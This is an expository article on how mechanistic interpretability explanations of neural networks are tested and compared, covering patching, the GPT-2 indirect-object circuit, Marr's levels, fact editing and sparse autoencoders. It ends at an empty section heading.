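# How mechanistic explanations of neural networks are judged, compared and revised

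## What a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by describing what happens inside them. Researchers pick a phenomenon, meaning a behaviour or capacity of a network, and look for the internal parts that produce it and how those parts work together. They usually end up with a high-level explanation, an account in terms of a few understandable variables and steps that leaves out most of the numerical detail. An example is "The model finds the name that occurs twice and discards it." Scientists in other fields have long had to ask how to tell whether such a claim is true, or better than a rival claim about the same system, and interpretability researchers have turned to philosophy of science and neuroscience for help.

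Mechanistic explanation is necessary because nobody writes a neural network's program by hand. People choose a training procedure, which produces the program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to interpret these programs to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that units in a small network could learn to encode interpretable properties. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what an image network had learned and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Later that decade, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect linguistic properties in a network's internal states. The current research programme dates from about 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues proposed treating networks as understandable features connected by understandable algorithms.

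### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function and passes the new list on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input are its activations, and they change with every input. A component is a part of the network as built, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines a component as anything that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation.

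Most language models are transformers, a design that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each. Each token position has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each earlier token and uses these weights to copy transformed information from those tokens' positions. The other main part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately. After the final layer, the network turns the last position's numbers into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the network gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

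A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a pattern of activation across many neurons, called a direction in activation space. A circuit is a set of connected components or features said to produce a given behaviour.

### A task and two interventions

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They generated the sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the network gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56. This regularity is the phenomenon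 that the explanation has to account for.

To learn which components the behaviour depends on, researchers change an internal value and watch the output. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Setting the component's output to zero is one way to do this, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a constant. They therefore replaced the output with its average over a reference set of sentences in which three unrelated names replaced Mary, John and John. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but loses the information about which name appeared twice.

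Activation patching replaces an activation with the value that the same component takes on a different input. For example, the network might run on the sentence about Mary and John while one attention head outputs what it would have output on a sentence about three other people. If the preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the head was carrying information the network needed. Wang and colleagues also used a finer version, path patching, which makes the swap only along chosen routes out of the head, to separate the head's direct effect on the logits from its effects through other heads. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that activation patching results can change with the substitute input and the measure of the output.

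### Mechanisms and sketches

The idea of a mechanism comes from the philosophy of biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three characterisations that philosophers cite most, and adds that mechanists have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

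Signalling between nerve cells illustrates these terms. One neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, changing its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. The organisation is their arrangement in space and time, since the two cells must be close together and the steps must happen in this order. In a mechanism written as A→B→C, the arrows are activities, so an explanation that lists A, B and C but can't name the activity that leads from B to C has a gap.

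An account with such gaps is a mechanism sketch. Machamer and colleagues take an example from the history of protein synthesis. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy for building a protein comes from and where in the cell the building happens, but it had no step that put the amino acids in order. A year later James Watson proposed a scheme that included this step, with amino acids dropping into differently shaped holes along an RNA molecule. Watson's scheme was more complete, but it was wrong, because the RNA of ribosomes turned out to be too similar across species to order their very different proteins. Zamecnik's sketch was right about the energy source and the site. An account can therefore be more complete without being more accurate, and a sketch is useful so long as its author marks the gaps.

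Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this model of explanation to neural networks. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of the image would point to the label, but wouldn't explain why the label outweighs the fruit. Researchers found the explanation by looking inside the network, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

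### Why a component that matters is not yet an explanation

Path patching on the sentences about Mary and John found three attention heads in the later layers whose replacement sharply reduced the logit difference. In Machamer's terms, this result identifies the entities but not their activity, because the same drop would occur whether the heads raised the score of "Mary" or lowered the score of "John", and whether they did so for all names or only some.

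In further tests, Wang and colleagues found that the heads put most of their attention (0.59 on average) on the correct name, and that the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a single name and looked at which tokens it promoted. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these Name Mover Heads. The entity now has an activity, but the arrow leading into it is still missing, because a head that copies whatever name it attends to could just as well copy "John". Something earlier in the network must make it attend to "Mary". Most of the remaining work on the circuit, which eventually included 26 heads, went into finding out what does this.

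Even the size of an effect can mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little of this work took it over. That result alone would suggest that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does), and give a parallel from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but if surgeons destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. Both experiments measure the effect of disrupting a part together with the response of everything around it.

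An explanation that stops too early can cause practical problems. Several studies had located factual knowledge, such as which city is the capital of France, in the middle MLP layers of GPT models, but Hase and colleagues later found that locating a fact there did not mean that intervening there would edit it effectively. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may be because researchers had assigned the layers a role in hindsight, without spelling out step by step how the network arrives at its answer.

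### The complaint about standards

Vilas and colleagues saw such cases as symptoms of a general problem. They observed that a great many studies treat "mechanistic explanation" as if it meant finding components with a causal effect, and they attributed this to a lack of agreement on how to build, evaluate and compare mechanistic explanations. The field had methods for measuring how well a given algorithm fits a given network, but no general framework for developing and refining the algorithms themselves.

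Critics had already charged that current practice produces a false sense of understanding and contradictory claims, that results from small models and artificial problems would not carry over to real ones, and that the field had never made clear what it means to understand a model mechanistically. These charges are hard to answer without shared standards. Researchers cannot show that a circuit explains a behaviour if nobody has agreed what would count as showing it, and two groups with conflicting accounts have no agreed way to settle the disagreement. Vilas and colleagues proposed to address this by borrowing a scheme from cognitive neuroscience for describing one capacity at several levels.

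Researchers have kept making this complaint despite several attempts to address it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote that researchers still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Later that year, Hu and colleagues wrote that there was still no general logic for drawing mechanistic claims from experimental results.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

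*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) addresses what counts as a mechanistic explanation. It calls an explanation valid if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, which for a language model maps text to probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes software to select tokens, call tools or run several models together. An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out first, is about this larger system, so it does not meet the model-level condition, though it may still be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the restriction reflects how the field happened to develop, and that explanations of single models may reveal little about a system of many interacting agents.

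An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether. As an example from machine learning, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an account of grokking, the sudden improvement some networks show on new data long after they have fitted their training data. Varma and colleagues explained it in 2023 by supposing that training favours the more "efficient" of two competing circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that efficiency is a helpful idea for the researcher rather than an entity in the network. This is their most debatable example, because efficiency in that account depends on the sizes of weights and logits, which researchers can measure.

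The causal-mechanistic condition requires an explanation to give a step-by-step chain from cause to effect. Correlations do not meet this condition. Shark attacks may predict ice cream sales, but only because hot weather drives both. Similarly, a probe may read a property off a network's layer, but networks can encode linguistic properties that they do not need for their task. The probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, not whether the network uses it. General laws also fail the condition. "Metals expand when heated" applies to a heated rod but does not describe how its vibrating atoms push one another apart.

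Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable, meaning it must yield predictions that could turn out wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), gives an example of an unfalsifiable claim, that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it. Even a year without seasons would not count against it. The claim that an attention head "helps whenever the context calls for it" is unfalsifiable in the same way.

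Read strictly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third condition requires a continuous chain "without any unexplained gaps", which hardly any published explanation has. Wang and colleagues state that they do not understand what the MLPs contribute to their task, although the network fails at it when they ablate all the MLPs after the first layer. Under the strict reading, their account is not a valid mechanistic explanation, though it is still a very good mechanism sketch. The companion paper, however, gives partial credit to methods that explain part of a network and could contribute to a full causal account.

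### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false of the network. Researchers call the fit between an explanation and its network faithfulness, and they use the word in two senses. Behavioural faithfulness is agreement on outputs. Wang and colleagues measured it by ablating everything outside their circuit, and found that the circuit alone kept 87% of the full network's logit difference. Explanatory faithfulness is agreement on the intermediate steps as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation *E* as faithful to a model *M* over a set of inputs *D* to the extent that the intermediate states *s*ᵢ that *E* gives for each layer *i* closely match *M*'s activations *x*ᵢ at that layer.

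One rule for completing the sentences about Mary and John is "give the name that is not the subject of the last clause". Another is "give the name that occurs only once". The two rules give the same answer on every sentence from the fifteen templates, so they match the network's outputs equally well. But they involve different steps, so at most one of them can describe how GPT-2 small completes the sentences.

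Wang and colleagues tested the network on passages where the two rules give different results. One opens with John and Mary going to the store, then adds that Mary had a good day, and ends with the unfinished "John gave a bottle of milk to". The first rule still gives "Mary", but the second gives no answer because both names now occur twice. The network preferred the wrong name on 23% of such passages, compared with less than 1% of the ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the network relies on detecting repetition. But the second rule does not fully explain the network's behavior, since the network still preferred "Mary" in about three quarters of the cases where that rule gives no answer.

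Nobody can compare a proposed explanation directly with the true one. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer, and interventions support it, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be far from the truth. This argument depends on strong tests, and they concede that the statistical tests now in use may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

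### The full trace

Any network can be explained by writing down every step of its computation, and this explanation passes every test so far. For GPT-2 small run on the sentence about Mary and John, it would list every multiplication, addition and intermediate value, from the first token to the logit for "Mary". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation.

The trace describes only the network, and the numbers in it are ones the network computes. Each number follows from earlier ones without a gap. The trace is falsifiable, because anyone can repeat the run and look for a discrepancy. It is also a formal proof that this input leads to this output. It is as faithful as an explanation can be, in both senses, because its intermediate states are the network's own activations.

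A reader could work through the full trace, more than a billion multiplications for this sentence, and still not know why the network predicts "Mary". Nothing in the trace marks the repetition of "John" as important. If "John" is changed to "Peter", the reader has to redo the whole calculation, and nothing indicates that the two runs have anything in common. Machamer and colleagues held that unbroken continuity between stages makes a mechanism intelligible. The trace has that continuity but is still unintelligible, because it describes every step at a level where all steps look alike.

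A stricter definition would exclude the trace. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, requires a mechanistic explanation to be "predictive on new examples", which the record of a single run is not. But this makes one quality of a good explanation part of the definition and leaves out others, such as simplicity. Whichever definition is used, some explanations that meet it will still be far better than others, and ranking them requires a different kind of criteria.

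## Describing one capacity at several levels

The full trace of a network's calculation is unintelligible because it describes every step in the same terms. One remedy is to describe the network several times in different terms and check that the descriptions fit together. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed this approach for the brain, and Vilas and colleagues adapted it for neural networks.

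Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. With decimal numerals, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it might contain gears or a silicon chip. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeats Marr's explanation that the register adds because shoppers expect a total that doesn't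 depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, and the rules of arithmetic guarantee this.

In 1976 Marr and Tomaso Poggio listed four "nearly independent" levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware that later writers dropped. Vilas and colleagues bring it back in a new form, as the level of primitive operations and representations, which are the building blocks of a system's algorithms. In a cash register, adding two single digits could be a primitive. The algorithm uses it repeatedly, and either gears or transistors can perform it.

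### A fact at four levels

Vilas and colleagues work through the example of factual recall, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

At the computational level, a fact is a triple *F* = (*S*, *R*, *A*) of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). A fact domain *D* is a set of such triples, such as those about political geography. The network receives an incomplete triple (*S*, *R*, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the gap, and must output a completed triple that belongs to *D*. This definition is more specific than the phrase "recalls facts". Any completion in *D* is correct, so "German" and "French" are both right answers for Switzerland's official language. The definition also doesn't depend on wording, so a sentence to complete and a multiple-choice question about the same fact are the same input.

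At the algorithmic level, Vilas and colleagues propose a procedure called attribute extraction, which they base on work by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda:

1. Take the subject alone and score every item in a fixed vocabulary, boosting the attributes associated with that subject.
2. Do the same for the relation alone, and again for the subject and relation together.
3. Combine the three lists of scores.
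4. Output the attribute with the highest combined score.

Suppose that "France" boosts "Paris", "French" and "euro", while "capital" boosts "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo". If each boost adds one point, "Paris" has the highest score because it is the only word on both lists.

The boosting step needs a primitive that can turn "France" into higher scores for "Paris" and "French". The candidate is a key-value memory, a set of paired vectors in which each key detects a pattern in the input and its value supplies the associated information. An MLP layer has this form. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input *x* is

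MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where the keys *k*ᵢ come from the layer's first weight matrix, the values *v*ᵢ from its second, and *f* is the non-linear function between them. If one key matches the activation for "France", the layer adds the paired value to the residual stream, and this can raise the score of "Paris". At the implementation level, then, MLP layers are suitable parts, and so are attention layers, which can also work as key-value memories.

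The formula holds for any MLP of this kind, including an untrained one with random weights, so calling a layer a key-value memory is not in itself an empirical finding. The empirical claim is that particular keys respond to particular subjects and that the paired values promote those subjects' attributes. Vilas and colleagues derive both predictions and add that they should differ from the predictions for an untrained network.

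### The same behaviour from different capacities

A behaviour is what a network observably does, and a capacity is the underlying ability that produces it. The two are easy to confuse because networks often learn shortcuts. A network that separates photographs of animals from photographs of objects may have an abstract representation of animals, or it may rely on grass in the background.

Models also use shortcuts in factual recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They judged that the model probably answered 510 of them using such shortcuts, and that 365 were too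 obscure for it to have memorised.

The earlier studies had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers add noise to the subject's tokens so that the network no longer gives its original answer, then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. When Saynova and colleagues separated exact recall from heuristics and guesses, they found that exact recall depended on middle MLP layers at the subject's position, as the earlier work had concluded. Heuristics and guesses depended more on late MLP layers at the last position. Their sorting is imperfect because they estimated whether a model had memorised a fact partly from Wikipedia page views. For the heuristic cases, however, they used invented people, about whom the model could not have memorised anything.

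The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks a capacity because it failed a task. Ku and colleagues note that a model may have an ability but fail because of how a question is phrased. To identify the capacity, researchers need inputs for which the candidate capacities would produce different answers, such as a question about a person with a Swedish-sounding name who was born in Brazil.

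### How one level limits another

Describing a capacity at several levels is useful because a finding at one level can rule out proposals at another. Vilas and colleagues recommend first checking whether the architecture can compute the proposed function. Some functions are uncomputable, some would take impractically long to compute, and some can't be computed by a particular kind of network.

State tracking shows why the check matters. The task is to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) presented the task as computer code and found that transformers still failed. Some linear recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a running state forward, did well. Yet in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that transformers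 trained on swaps consistently learn one of two workable mechanisms. One closely resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. A longer sequence needs more rounds of combining, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to do them in. It may therefore be able to track swaps only up to a certain length, and the computational description should include that limit.

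Hypotheses at a higher level can also guide work at lower ones. Vilas and colleagues recall that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but understood each structure's role much better once they had hypotheses about the computational steps.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Vilas and colleagues' main example of what goes wrong without this guidance is the mismatch described earlier between locating facts and editing them. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate factual recall in early-to-middle MLP layers and built an editing method, ROME, on that finding. ROME treats a layer's second weight matrix *W* as a memory that maps a key *k* for the subject to a value *v*. It adds a change Δ so that (*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*\*, where *v*\* leads to a new answer. For example, an edit might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

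Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and computed two quantities for each fact at a range of layers. The tracing effect is the share of the correct answer's lost probability that comes back when researchers restore the layer's activations:

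(*p*restored − *p*noised) / (*p*original − *p*noised)

The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability after the edit, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

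ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They concluded that the two methods suit different questions. Tracing measures where the network carries information about a fact as it runs, while an edit at one layer can override information that built up at others.

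Vilas and colleagues suspect that the interventions did not work as predicted because there was no step-by-step account. They add that "perhaps" the interventions would have worked if researchers had first proposed a theoretically motivated sequence of operations. On this view, edits guided by an account of the steps should do better than edits guided only by effects on the output.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on three models with seven to nine billion weights. In one set of experiments, they changed the sport that the models associated with certain athletes. They retrained either the components that causal tracing identified or the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport before later components extract it as the answer. Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the edited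 models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. These results support Vilas and colleagues, although the retraining test was informative for only one of the editing tasks.

Later work casts doubt on whether each step has a single location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for sets of layers that are enough to retrieve a fact, but only if every layer in the set is kept. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they processed her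 name through selected layers only, used activations from a run about Bill Gates for the skipped layers, and checked whether the model still answered "German". In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the average path had about six steps, counting the initial encoding of the name. For about 80% of facts, a second, longer path through deeper layers also worked.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a stage the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. They don't know whether the model uses the second paths in ordinary runs. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports evidence of more compact storage, with a few neurons in early layers acting as access points to the model's knowledge of some people and things. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that models store facts partly by task format. If so, a definition that ignores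 wording is too coarse.

A successful edit is weak evidence of where a capacity is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. A probe picked out 16 heads, and the best possible edit to those heads made the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads did, but so did the best edits to 16 heads chosen at random. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of those edits worked just as well.

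People can edit a model without knowing exactly where a computation happens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so the researchers chose layers by trying them. Mainstream methods still edit early MLP layers, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). Redundancy across layers does matter for an explanation, though, because a step such as "boost the attributes of France" can be a correct part of the algorithm even if no single layer carries it out.

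### Starting from the algorithm or from the parts

Researchers disagree about whether to work top-down or bottom-up. Top-down work begins with a capacity and a possible algorithm and looks for matching parts, while bottom-up work begins with the parts and builds towards the behaviour. Chris Olah has described the bottom-up aim as studying models "without a priori theories".

Li and colleagues' study of swaps is a good case for working top-down. Theorists had already constructed the associative scan as a way for transformers to track state, so the researchers had a precise candidate to compare with trained models. They also found a second mechanism, which first computes whether the overall rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, ruling out half of the possible orders, and then uses a scan to choose among the rest. The danger of working top-down is that evidence for the expected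 algorithm may fit another one just as well.

Induction heads are the best-known success of bottom-up work. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. Researchers first described them in very small transformers and then found them in larger models, where they contribute to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. But the bottom-up approach is easiest with small models and simple tasks, and it may not scale to the capacities people most want to explain. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, object that researchers discovered in-context learning through prompting, and that interpretability has mostly confirmed hypotheses people already had.

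Neuroscientists have tried a radical version of the bottom-up approach. They mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone did not explain the worm's behaviour. The Human Connectome Project aimed to map the human brain's connections, and some of its supporters expected explanations of mental abilities to follow. One critic concluded that such efforts had "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues give two reasons why this approach falls short. Circuits rarely correspond one-to-one with the functions they carry out, and researchers who claim to start without a theory still have to choose which parts to record, what to disturb and which behaviours to watch.

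Interpretability researchers with access to a network's weights start with a complete and exact wiring diagram, which neuroscientists spent years trying to get. The diagram still leaves much unexplained, so Vilas and colleagues recommend working from the highest and lowest levels of description at once and revising each description when it conflicts with another.

### Objections to the levels

Critics of Marr's scheme doubt that its levels separate cleanly. Vilas and colleagues answer that computer science already distinguishes a problem from the algorithms that solve it, and that the implementation level has its own vocabulary of layers and heads. They concede that algorithms and primitives are harder to tell apart. In their example, boosting attributes is a step of the algorithm and a key-value memory is the primitive that carries it out, but one could break the memory down further into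 matching a key and adding a value. They would call something a primitive if there is evidence that it is a basic building block of the system, such as its recurrence across models and tasks. Ku and colleagues go further, saying that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. This weakens the case that the levels are independent, but researchers can still use the levels to specify which kind of claim they are making.

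The "why" part of the computational level is harder to defend. Vilas and colleagues suggest that factual recall emerges because models are used in settings where people expect true answers, such as chatbots. That cannot be the reason in GPT-J, which recalls many facts although its developers trained it only to predict text. Ku and colleagues look to the training objective instead. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is common in text, even on tasks where this should not matter. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this prediction in 2024. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, which is rarer in text.

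A network's training objective helps explain why it behaves as it does, and researchers can use it to predict surprising errors. But everything a language model learns in pretraining comes from the same objective, next-token prediction, so that objective doesn't explain why the model has one capacity and lacks another. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that people know the hardware, architecture and objective of these models and still fail to predict many of their abilities. Developers also train most current models further, on human ratings and reasoning problems, so these models no longer have a single objective.

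It is also unclear how much the scheme helps researchers choose between explanations. It shows what is wrong with the full trace, which covers only the implementation level, and it counts against accounts whose levels contradict each other. But in one possible rival to attribute extraction, the network stores "France" and "capital" together as one key, with "Paris" as its value. This account describes the same problem, primitive and layers, and is just as complete. An experiment might separate the two, since only attribute extraction predicts that "capital" alone will raise the score of "Rome". Vilas and colleagues ask researchers to run such comparisons, using tests that a false account would probably fail. If both accounts passed, the four levels would give no reason to prefer either.

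## Choosing the parts an explanation refers to

Attribute extraction and its rival give different accounts of how a network stores the capital of France, but both refer to the same parts, the keys and values of MLP layers. Other explanations could divide the same network differently. Their units could be attention heads or MLP neurons (GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons), or directions in activation space that don't line up with any single neuron. A unit can also be a subspace of several dimensions. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and a circle needs two dimensions. The weights can also be split into simpler pieces, each of which is supposed to do one job. Researchers call any such division a decomposition.

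The decomposition limits every later claim, because a circuit can contain only the units its author started with. If one neuron responds to both cats and cars, a researcher who tests it only on pictures of animals will call it a cat detector, and one who ablates it to remove the concept of a cat will also damage the concept of a car. Units can also be too small. Hu and colleagues give an example from the prefrontal cortex that a study of single neurons would have missed. Scientists could still read the details of a task from the activity of a population of neurons after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for those details.

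### Quarter-neurons

Philosophers of science had already run into this problem. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that accounts such as Machamer and colleagues' let in far too many explanations. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter when it is exposed to neurotransmitter. In the textbook explanation, the molecules bind to channels in the cell's membrane and the channels open. Sodium rushes in and changes the voltage, the change spreads along the cell, and calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. Franklin-Hall then constructs three other models, all of which have organised parts that change in regular ways:

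- One says that binding makes the membrane vibrate and that calcium entry follows the vibration. The vibration does happen every time, but it is a side effect. This is a causation error.
- Another cuts the cell into four chunks, each a quarter of its length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on to the last, which releases neurotransmitter. Every step is true and causal, but the model explains nothing. This is a carving error.
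- The last describes the motion of every atom, much as the full trace lists every multiplication. This is a zooming error.

Mechanists reply that a good explanation cites real causes, divides a system into its natural parts and describes it at the right level. Franklin-Hall agrees, but points out that these phrases only name the desired result. They don't provide an independent test that would rule out counting a quarter of a neuron as a part.

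The philosopher Carl Craver has proposed several tests for whether a component is real. Different kinds of device should be able to detect it, people should be able to manipulate it to change something else, it should exist under normal conditions, and its properties should be stable. A quarter of a neuron passes all of these tests. Requiring the most stable parts possible would be too strict, since it would lead down to fundamental particles. Craver's more sophisticated test, mutual manipulability, requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and that setting the whole to work can change what the part does. A quarter of a neuron passes this test too. An electron micrograph shows the density of material in each region, but the scientist still decides where one part ends and the next begins.

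Franklin-Hall objects that accepting whatever parts competent scientists use only reports their practice and doesn't explain it. The advice to describe a system one level below the phenomenon doesn't help either, because identifying that level requires already knowing what the components are. Some mechanists borrow an account of causation from elsewhere, which Franklin-Hall considers reasonable. Others appeal to "activities" but offer no general way to tell an activity from a correlation.

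### What the architecture supplies

Like a quarter of a biological neuron, an arbitrary group of neurons in a neural network can pass Craver's tests even though nobody would accept it as a component. For example, all the even-numbered neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small can be treated as a single part. Researchers can record this part's activations, change them by changing the prompt, and change the model's output by ablating the part.

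Causal claims are much easier to test in neural networks. Researchers can change a suspected cause and nothing else, which makes a mistake like the vibrating membrane easy to expose.

The architecture also sets some boundaries between parts. An MLP applies its non-linear function *f* to each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's axes, which mixes the neurons together, would change the results of *f*. The residual stream has no such boundaries. Its axes can be rotated without changing the network's outputs, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match (leaving aside some details of normalisation). A single number in the residual stream therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, unlike a neuron's activation.

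A network's designers define its neurons before training, but training need not give each neuron one intelligible job, and for years it seemed not to. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, a neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons gives each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations and lets the directions overlap. Anthropic researchers later based their study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet on this hypothesis. If it is right, the natural parts are these directions, and researchers need a tool to find them.

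### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Their main version works as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on a billion tokens of text and record the residual stream *h* at each token.
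2. Compute a score for each of 16,384 features, *z* = σ(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc), where σ keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the activation as *ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec. Each column of *W*dec is one feature's direction, so *ĥ* is a weighted sum of 64 directions plus a constant.
4. Adjust the SAE's weights to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and repeat.

Some other versions let the number of active features vary and add a penalty for using many of them. After training, people or language models read the passages where a feature is active and label the feature, for example as "names of cities".

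The rebuilt activations captured 89% of the variance in the originals, so an explanation that uses these features leaves out the other 11%. The training objective favours directions that rebuild activations using few features at a time. It does not measure what GPT-2 does next, so later layers may not use the same directions. The researcher chooses the total number of features and how many can be active at once.

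### Whether the features are canonical

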